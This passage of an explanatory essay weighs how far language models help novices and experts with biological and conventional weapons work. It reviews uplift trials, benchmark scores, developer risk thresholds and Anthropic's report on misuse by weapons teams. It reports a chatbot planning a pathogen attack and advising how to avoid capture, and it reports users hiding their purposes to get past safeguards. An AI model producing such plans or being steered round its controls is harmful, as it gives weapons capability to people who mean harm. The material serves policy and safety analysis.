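She reads in the service sheet that she should check the "endshake" of the balance wheel. A model can explain that the wheel's axle should have a very small amount of up-and-down play, and she can then ask how small, and what too much looks like. A textbook has to be written at one level for every reader. Here the barrier is the years of study needed to follow ordinary technical prose, and a model lowers it a good deal.

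Simplification also drops exceptions. "Put a little oil on each bearing" is a fair summary of many watch service sheets, but watchmakers normally leave the pallet fork's bearings dry. Readers who most need the simple version are the least likely to notice what it left out.

### Diagnosing a fault

When she describes the symptom, the model suggests that the watch may be magnetized. Magnetism can make the coils of the hairspring stick together, which effectively shortens the spring. Because the hairspring sets the watch's pace, the watch then runs fast. She can test for this by holding a compass beside the watch, and a cheap demagnetizer will fix it. A watchmaker would have told her the same thing in a minute, but she didn't know one. Of the six, this is the most like the telephone calls between Collins's laboratories.

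OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an attempt to test such knowledge in biology. With the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the company wrote unpublished multiple-choice questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. To answer the "tacit knowledge" questions, a person would have to know people in the field or track down people who had written papers on the subject. Only people who had tried a procedure would know the answers to the "troubleshooting" questions. None of the models tested, which are now more than a year old, beat the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent, but all of them beat 63 per cent, the cutoff for the top fifth of individual experts with doctorates.

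Knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice question is tacit only in the sense that few people have written it down. The questions also describe the fault correctly, but a beginner has to notice it first. Someone learning to repair a watch can photograph a bent spring but not a screw that feels too tight, and she may leave out the detail that matters because it looked normal to her. She can check the watch against her phone's clock every morning, but a failing cell culture may give her no visible sign that anything is wrong. In the laboratory trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices who had a model grew less confident in its helpfulness between the second and eighth weeks, and the researchers suggest that beginners may need demonstrations more than text.

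### Questions nobody asked

A beginner taking apart a mechanical watch has to let the mainspring unwind slowly before she removes the pallet fork. Otherwise, the wheels will spin out of control and may break. She wouldn't search for this warning, because she doesn't know the danger exists. A language model may include it without being asked, since writers who explain how to dismantle a watch usually mention it.

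In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. The chatbot explained how to alter a notorious pathogen so that treatments would fail, then planned an attack, with advice on causing more deaths and avoiding capture. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told The New York Times. The company added some safeguards after his tests, though he thought them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the model, so outsiders cannot check how good the plan was. His reaction is still worth taking seriously because he has advised the US government on biological threats and presumably does not surprise easily.

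Unrequested advice is most useful to someone who can sort it. The Simons Foundation's *Meet Denario* describes an AI research assistant tested by experts, who judged most of its output unsuitable but found that about 10 per cent raised an interesting question or finding. A specialist can quickly discard the other 90 per cent, but a beginner might have to try it. Our watch owner may get twenty tips and not know that the one about the mainspring matters more than the reminder to work on a clean table. If the model doesn't mention the mainspring, she won't know that anything is missing.

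### Several disciplines in one plan

A chemist would recommend alcohol for cleaning old grease off metal parts, but a watchmaker knows that alcohol also dissolves shellac, the natural resin that holds the jewels on a watch's pallet fork. Someone needs both facts to clean a watch safely. Gottweis and colleagues call the general problem a "breadth and depth conundrum", because scientists need ever more specialised expertise, yet leaps in understanding may still come from connecting distant fields.

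This may matter more to trained people than to beginners. A biologist needs little help with biology but may know nothing about engineering or logistics. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the most secure US laboratories, told The New York Times that experienced people often have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon. He thought that chats containing logistical details could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Palacios, who doubted that amateurs could succeed, also worried about experienced people using AI.

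Mistakes are hard to catch where two fields meet. A plan can combine good chemistry with good watchmaking and still fail because the chemicals dissolve the glue, and a specialist in either subject might approve their own half. A team of experts would find some of these mistakes by arguing over the plan. A beginner can ask the model to check its own plan, which sometimes works, but she cannot tell whether the check has missed something.

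### When the model does the work

An agent could order the demagnetising device, compare sellers of spare springs, analyse a recording of the ticking to measure how fast the watch runs, and book a professional if the repair fails. The user no longer has to understand each step, which removes an obstacle but also a check, because the agent may have paid for the wrong spring before she has read its reasoning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the distinctive danger of such systems is that they combine "knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution".

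An agent on her laptop still can't do the physical work on the watch, such as holding tweezers. It can control equipment that somebody has already automated, which some laboratories have, but sellers and contractors can also refuse an order or report it.

She will probably fix the magnetism without opening the case. If the watch needs a full service, Palacios is right that her first attempt will almost certainly fail. But hobbyists learn to service watches, usually after ruining a few cheap movements, and a patient adviser might help them ruin fewer. His comparison is weaker evidence about someone who can keep trying.

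### Putting experts' skill into words

Experts such as watchmakers often cannot explain how they do their work. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could explain an expert's skill by studying what the expert does. They gave GPT-4o 320 real exchanges between mathematics tutors and young pupils. Each exchange ended in a pupil's mistake and came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The researchers then asked the model to write out the experts' thinking as a series of steps.

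The researchers then recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics, and kept 456 after excluding those who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions. Each person saw one of four guides, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far, on average, the novices' scores fell below the experts' on the same mistakes.

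| Guide that the novices saw | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without any examples | 0.48 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the examples, in exactly three steps | 0.46 |
| Drawn by earlier researchers from interviews with four expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the examples, in any number of steps | −0.09 |

The best guide beat the experts' own account by about half a point, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The margin of error runs from 0.78 points ahead to 0.61 behind, so the negative figure is not evidence that novices overtook the experts.

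About four-fifths of the best guide's advantage over the interview guide came from caring, and Cho and colleagues found no significant difference in usefulness between the two. The best guide told novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of their replies opened with something like "Good try". That is sound teaching, but an expert could surely have mentioned it if asked. It is more like Collins's rough electrodes, a useful fact that nobody had mentioned, than a skill that can't be put into words.

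Language models also did the scoring. Eight experienced tutors who scored a sample ranked the replies much as GPT-4o did overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed with it less about usefulness (0.54). In a separate test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, two sets of general teaching tips did about as well overall as the extracted guide, though the guide scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness. The method also needed a capable model. Guides from Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not improve the replies.

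The tutoring involved no manual skill, and everything an expert tutor did in these exchanges was in text the model could read. A transcript of a watchmaker at work would leave out the pressure of the tweezers, and a video would capture only part of it. Cho and colleagues describe mathematics tutoring as relatively observable and structured, and they measured only short-term learning.

The model also needed records of experts at work, because the guide it wrote without them did no better than the interviews. Hardly any such records of weapons work are public, but a government weapons laboratory has decades of them. The designer who told MacKenzie and Spinardi that he could not get his judgement into a classified textbook might convey it better today by giving a model his old decisions. That would help a state keep its expertise without spreading it to anyone else.

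### "Already public"

Relman was one of several experts who spoke to The New York Times in April 2026. Some of them shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the newspaper, many from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Another scientist, who requested anonymity, had asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic. He judged the 8,000-word answer partly inaccurate but still a significant help to someone with bad intentions. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists. One, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the proposed ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic".

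Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the chats did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the material in Esvelt's Gemini chats publicly available and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act.

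The information may well have been public already, but that answers only the narrow worry that a model will reveal a secret. The service sheet for the watch, the forum posts, the chemistry of shellac and the warning about the mainspring were all public too, but the beginner could not have used most of this information without help. Judge Warren made a similar point in 1979 when he held that putting public facts together takes skill. The companies also sell their models partly on the promise that asking one is better than searching.

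The reply about insufficient detail is stronger, because it concerns what a reader could do with the text. Outsiders cannot judge it from the article, which rightly leaves out the dangerous parts. Experts may also overrate such text, since they fill its gaps from their own training without noticing. In 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help in assembling a deadly pathogen, got accurate instructions, and put the separate ingredients into test tubes, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House. This showed that he could acquire the ingredients, but he is a professional genetic engineer, and he stopped before the assembly, where a novice would be most likely to fail. Only a comparison between novices with and without a model can measure how much the model helps them.

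### Passing on knowledge and inferring something new

The help with the watch was mostly information that somebody had already written down. A model can also reach a conclusion that appears in none of its sources, and the argument that the information was already public does not apply to that conclusion.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with harmless puzzles. In one, researchers trained a model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, without writing out any intermediate reasoning. No single document contained the answer, but three distances from known cities are usually enough to locate another. Other models learned that a coin was biased from the results of individual tosses, or worked out a function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

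A developer who removed every document that named the city would therefore not have removed the knowledge. A model could likewise infer a dangerous fact that someone had deleted from the training text but left implied in a hundred harmless papers. In nuclear physics, a correct inference might even match information the government classifies, although the model had read only public text. However, the hints about a weapon are less clear, and less certain to be sufficient, than three distances, which fix a point on a map almost mechanically.

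Google's Co-Scientist has suggested an explanation that researchers had found in the laboratory but not yet published. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent ten years working out how certain virus-like packages of DNA get into many different species of bacteria. As Levey reports in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they realised that checking the system's answer to a new question might take years, so they asked it this one. Two days later, it returned several suggestions, including the team's own finding that the packages pick up tails from different bacteria-infecting viruses. Google told Penadés that it had no access to his unpublished research.

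The system had access to a 2023 paper by the same group that covered much of the same material, and Penadés has said that all the pieces were in print, but in different places. The researchers had at first assumed a limit on where the tails could come from, and the system may have succeeded partly because it did not make this assumption. But nobody had published the conclusion, and a group of leading specialists had needed years to reach it. According to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, the researchers thought the system would have saved them years in forming the hypothesis, but they would still have had to do the experiments. They recognised the right suggestion on the system's list because they had already done those experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it was opening the system to individual researchers, with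 classifiers (programs that label requests as concerning or harmless) to flag unethical research goals.

AI models can also design biological material that may not exist in nature. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, used a biological model called Evo to design a virus that destroys harmful bacteria. He told The New York Times that the latest version can design proteins to fight cancer and could also invent toxins that nobody has seen. Evo works with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language, but a language model can operate such tools for someone who does not know how. Many computer-generated designs do not work, and only laboratory tests can show which ones do. Untested designs are therefore of little use to a novice, but a state programme with a good laboratory can start testing them.

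## What trials and tests have measured

An uplift trial gives two groups of people the same task, one with an AI model and the other with only the internet, and compares their results. Researchers have run such trials on written plans, test questions and, much less often, practical laboratory work. Models have looked most useful for test questions and least useful for laboratory work.

### Written plans

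RAND and OpenAI each published an early trial in January 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a large biological attack, and experts scored the plans. There was no statistically significant difference between the scores of teams with a model and teams without one. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but either gain could easily have been due to chance. Both results fitted the common view at the time that models added little to what people could already find on the internet. However, RAND's teams used public versions of the models that refused some requests, so RAND's result partly reflected those refusals.

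Later models did better in trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. Anthropic accepts that a written plan is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't test practical skill, access to materials or persistence.

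Averages from such trials can mislead when most people fail. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, the company's new open-weight model, and averaged 0.4 points. The other ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, and averaged 6.6. But nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to 1.1.

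Reflection AI concluded from its trial that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift. The results do suggest that most people without scientific training make no progress in five hours, even with a recent model.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners released in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Many questions include an image. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones to get credit for it.

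SecureBio gave experts questions in their own specialities, allowing 15 to 30 minutes for each question and any help except language models and colleagues. The experts scored about 22 per cent on average. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts in early 2025.

The all-or-nothing scoring widens the gap between experts and models. Suppose every question has six statements, and a test-taker has the same probability p of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p⁶. Someone who scores 21 per cent would judge about 77 per cent of the statements correctly, and someone who scores 56 per cent would judge about 91 per cent correctly. The second is still clearly better, but the low score does not mean that virologists misjudge most statements about virology.

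Open-weight models have since outscored the experts too. SecureBio revised the test in July 2026, and Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no image. Experts score 21.1 per cent on these questions, while the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 per cent and Beam scored 52 per cent. The questions have changed since 2025, so these figures do not show how much models have improved. On a companion test about human pathogens of biosecurity concern, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 per cent. The reference score for that test is 31 per cent, which is higher than the median expert's score.

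Until about 2025, developers could cite below-expert scores as evidence that their models were safe. METR notes that developers can no longer do this, because models now beat experts on most biology tests. A high score is much harder to interpret than a low one, because it doesn't measure what a beginner could do with the answers.

### Novices with and without models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave such questions to novices. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between questions with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each. Together they covered eight sets of tasks, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.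 Participants working with models could use several from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

The paper reports that novices with models were "4.16 times more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares odds instead of percentages. Average accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high, rising from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the 4.16 figure without explaining that it is an odds ratio.

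| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogen test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA design on a computer | 16.7% | 77.8% | none tested |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | none tested |

Novices using AI models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5 per cent and the novices 25.3 per cent.

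The long virology task was the exception. People did about as well on it without a model, probably because Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that described the underlying method. This suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere came from finding and selecting information, though the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests.

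Models working alone often beat novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent, nearly twice the score of novices using models. Novices using models did beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few participants found some of its questions in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers to it early. Zhang and colleagues take the novices' result as a sign that working back and forth with a model has particular value, though the questions found online may be a simpler explanation.

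Most people who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this to show that the staff had little reason to cheat. But the staff also had little reason to spend hours going through search results, so they presumably tried less hard than an attacker would, which may have lowered the internet-only scores.

The paper also states that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This figure may overstate how easily safeguards can be bypassed, because many of the questions were ordinary enough that a model had no reason to refuse, and some participants may never have run into a safeguard.

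Novices were also overconfident, which is a problem for anyone who means to act on the answers. When they said they were completely certain, those with models were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 35 per cent for those without.

### The laboratory trial

Before 2025, published hands-on trials had about ten participants at most. Anthropic ran one in 2024 in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many had claimed. It then helped pay for a larger study through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

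The larger study was the randomised trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their only training was in safety and, before they were randomly assigned to groups, four hours on how to use language models.

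Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each person was in. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence.

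Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, which convert into people as follows.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
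| Measuring genetic material | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

Four people with models and five without them completed the core sequence. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, and reached it only among those who attended nearly every session.

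The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the model group reached each step in 21 of the 22 cases. This is some evidence that the model helped, but it is weaker than the count suggests. Participants had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a group that started ahead would tend to stay ahead.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core sequence, so luck affecting one or two participants could have reversed the result. If six people with models had finished instead of four, the model group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8 per cent against 6.6.

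Chance could easily hide a real effect in a trial of this size. Suppose a novice with only the internet has a 4 per cent chance of completing the sequence, and a model doubles it to 8 per cent. On average, about three people would finish without a model and about six with one. But the numbers vary from trial to trial, and in about one trial in ten, fewer people would finish with the model than without it. The observed result is therefore compatible with a model that doubles a novice's chances.

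If the model raised the chance of finishing from 4 to 20 per cent, about 15 people in the model group should finish. Four or fewer would finish in only about one in 4,000 such trials, so the trial can reject an effect that large.

The trial's own analysis leads to the same conclusion. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the data fit anything from a model cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half.

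The researchers had expected far more completions. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4 per cent of the model group (about 31) would succeed. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent, or about 9 and 21 people. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent.

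After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit for the core sequence is also 2.62, but it comes from a different calculation.) If 12 novices in 100 would complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 17 would with a language model, with an interval from 9 to 31. The researchers estimated a probability of about 85 per cent that language models help at all. Because they chose this analysis afterwards, it deserves less trust than the registered one, though several versions of it gave similar answers.

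The trial ruled out the very large effects that some people had inferred from test scores, but it is much weaker evidence that models were useless. One of the trial's researchers reports in a METR article that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

### Why test scores and bench results diverge

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two 2026 studies and suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. This is probably right, but the two figures can't be compared directly, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds on all-or-nothing questions and 1.4 is a ratio of success rates in the lab. The studies also tested different people on different tasks.

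The expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, described it in the right terms and listed the possible explanations. In the laboratory, novices had to do all this themselves, and 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded a picture. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

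But poor advice also held them back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and RAND, examined the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing pieces of DNA, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had requested both correct and incorrect pieces, then used the incorrect ones. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Many novices had therefore failed before their manual skill mattered. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41 per cent (12 of 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

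The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, because those who chose correctly were probably more capable and might also have been better at the hands-on work. The recount also covers only people with models. It shows that the models often failed to prevent a mistake, but not that people with only the internet chose better. According to the original paper, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

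Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable, particularly for the parts of the work done on a screen. It is unclear how many of the other 17 people, who had chosen correctly and still failed, a better model could have helped.

Success in the laboratory was also concentrated in a few people. Everyone who produced the virus had already succeeded at growing cells, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed the core sequence. If those two successes had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. Some novices were evidently much better at this kind of work than others, which can be missed when looking only at averages. The risk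 may depend more on how much a model helps these novices than on how much it helps a typical volunteer.

The trial also provides evidence in the dispute over tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a teacher, yet 42 of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor defence. The cell result partly supports their argument, but few participants completed the whole sequence, even though the laboratory was ready, the materials were on hand and the virus was easier to make than influenza.

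OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw experimental data. These tasks look more like ordinary laboratory work than many existing tests, which use tidy figures selected for scientific papers. Real experiments fail and produce ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A model that does well on the new tasks might give better advice in the lab, but a novice would still have to collect the data.

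### Newer models and trained scientists

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, though Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running some. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. AI companies launched four new leading models while it was under way. METR's article proposes a trial about every six months, not tied to any one product launch, to check what the results of quicker tests mean. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

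No published laboratory trial has also tested whether models help trained scientists make something dangerous. The evidence on this question comes from written exercises, such as OpenAI's 2024 trial. In a planning exercise described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a safety report that accompanies the model), biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. Graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

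Laboratory trials with trained scientists would be harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit. The novices' trial could check whether people had carried out known procedures, but a trial of original research has no agreed measure of success. Researchers would also have to make sure the trial did not produce dangerous knowledge.

### How developers set thresholds

AI companies use this evidence to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known threat. It reaches a higher level, Critical, if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence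 that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Anthropic divides the risk in a similar way. Its CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons and people with basic technical training, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable groups. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic had to decide how much help was too much, and it was assessing its own product.

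Both companies acted before anyone had shown uplift in a laboratory. Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. That standard puts the burden of proof on showing that a model doesn't provide such help, so a weak trial is less reassuring. The 2026 trial had only nine completions, too few to rule out a doubling, so it gave Anthropic no strong reason to remove the protections.

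Reflection AI uses a different standard and rates Beam's biological and chemical risks as "Limited", meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models. Its evidence on chemistry is thin. Beam answered 62.4 per cent of 408 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 78.2 per cent for the best open-weight model. An outside evaluation supported the rating. Chemistry has had no laboratory trial comparable to the one in biology.

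Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for a single release, because an attacker who could not get Beam would download another model. Over many releases, the comparison can fail. If each new model were 5 per cent more useful to an attacker than the last, every developer could honestly call its own contribution immaterial, but the danger would double after about 14 releases. If a company misjudges a model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

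## Recorded use of AI by weapons makers and scientists

Trials measure what volunteers can do with a model under conditions that researchers choose. AI companies can also see what their customers try to do, though they publish little about it. One of the few detailed accounts is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, which covers activity that the company cut off between December 2025 and August 2026.

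The report includes six cases of work on conventional weapons and five of biological research. Ordinary missiles and drones take scarce specialists to build, though they are not weapons of mass destruction, and these cases show what such people want from a language model. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical of misuse. None of the eleven cases involved its most powerful models, the Fable and Mythos classes. In most cases, people hid their location or the purpose of their work to get past Anthropic's controls, and some regained access after a ban.

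### A missile team in Yemen

A team in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider, which would manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers for guidance software, which steers a missile and keeps it stable in flight. Team members ran several copies of the model at once and assigned each a job, such as writing code, reviewing that code or doing research. Anthropic compares this to a manager dividing work among a small engineering staff. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests but let others through.

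The team test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed. Anthropic infers this because the team asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. The company found no evidence that the team had fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies, but by then the team had built an offline toolkit for simulating flights that runs without Claude.

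Anthropic writes that banning every account it could find "shut down the whole operation" in the four cases where people were developing weapons. This overstates the effect in Yemen, where the ban may have ended the team's use of Claude, but the team kept its toolkit, its hardware and whatever it had learned.

Anthropic did not name the people involved. The news agency AP noted that the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement, control northern Yemen. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" to suppose that they would rely on open sources to develop military capabilities. He said their forces had built up their own modern production technology during the war.

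Al-Assad's denial is more compatible with Anthropic's account than it appears. A movement with its own weapons workshops fits the sort of user Anthropic describes, and it could rely mainly on its own technology while some of its engineers used a chatbot to write code. If the team had no connection to the Houthis, the Houthis would presumably want to find out who was firing rockets in their territory.

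Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, told AP that the Houthis might be asking Claude about hypersonic missiles but had nowhere near the capacity to build them. He thought they probably wanted to depend less on shipments from Iran. The Houthis already have Iranian-made missiles that can fly more than 2,000 kilometres, so the planned ballistic missile would have let them produce a type of weapon they had previously imported.

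### The Chinese and Russian cases

The other five cases involved three users in China and two groups or individuals in Russia. The table lists all six cases, with Anthropic's assessment of who was behind each.

| Who | What they used Claude for | How far the work went |
|---|---|---|
| Team in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | One rocket test, apparently a failure |
| Person linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Specification and proposal for an anti-torpedo system | Documents and parts of the software |
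| Small freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code running on real circuit boards |
| Defence researcher in China | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions |
| Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers and drafting purchase documents | Requests to suppliers, and at least one order described as shipped |
| Leader of a three-person intelligence team in China | Briefings on directed-energy weapons, such as high-power microwaves | Reports meant for senior officials |

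According to Anthropic, people in the first four cases used Claude to build and refine software for weapons hardware "with which they already had expertise and to which they had access". This finding is more useful for understanding the spread of weapons knowledge than the alarming details of the cases, because these people already had much of the knowledge, materials and practical skill that success may depend on.

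The Russian drone team is the closest case to the fear that AI will let small groups do what once took a large organisation. Anthropic judged its members to be freelancers who mixed civilian and military work, and eight of their nine accounts had handled only ordinary jobs. They wanted drones that would choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other state bodies, which Anthropic could not verify. But the team also had ties to a university research centre, and a swarm that works in simulation is still some way from being usable in battle.

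Much of the other work was paperwork. The anti-torpedo proposal was more than 200 pages long, and its author repeatedly told Claude to act as a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticism to improve the next draft. The researcher working on air defences had links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, and partway through the project changed the software's default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran another model on a private network, where Anthropic could not see it.

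The Chinese intelligence team drew on public sources, including material about a microwave weapon that had become public only days earlier. It used Claude to compile a 23-page report on a foreign military's programmes and tried to work out who supplied a particular component. Compiling public information was also the issue in the *Progressive* case. The briefings were for restricted circulation among Chinese leaders, so publicly available facts probably ended up in secret documents.

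The Moscow procurement manager was looking for goods with both civilian and military uses, and wrote to a director that the plan would get round European trade controls. The search required no weapons knowledge from Claude. Requests for prices and lists of suppliers look mundane one at a time, which Anthropic admits makes such work particularly hard to detect. The case shows that a model can help people obtain materials as well as knowledge, even if it only does routine purchasing work.

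### Replacing scarce engineers

Weapons programmes compete for a small supply of trained people. Engineers who can write guidance software are less rare than nuclear weapons designers, but they are expensive, and most could take safer, better-paid jobs.

As an invented example, suppose a missile takes 20 person-years of skilled work, half on software and half on building and testing hardware. A model that cut the software work by four-fifths would reduce the total to 12 person-years. A state with a fixed staff could then complete five such projects in the time it used to need for three. Even if the model did all the software work, 10 person-years of hardware work would remain, and a group with nobody to do it still couldn't build a missile.

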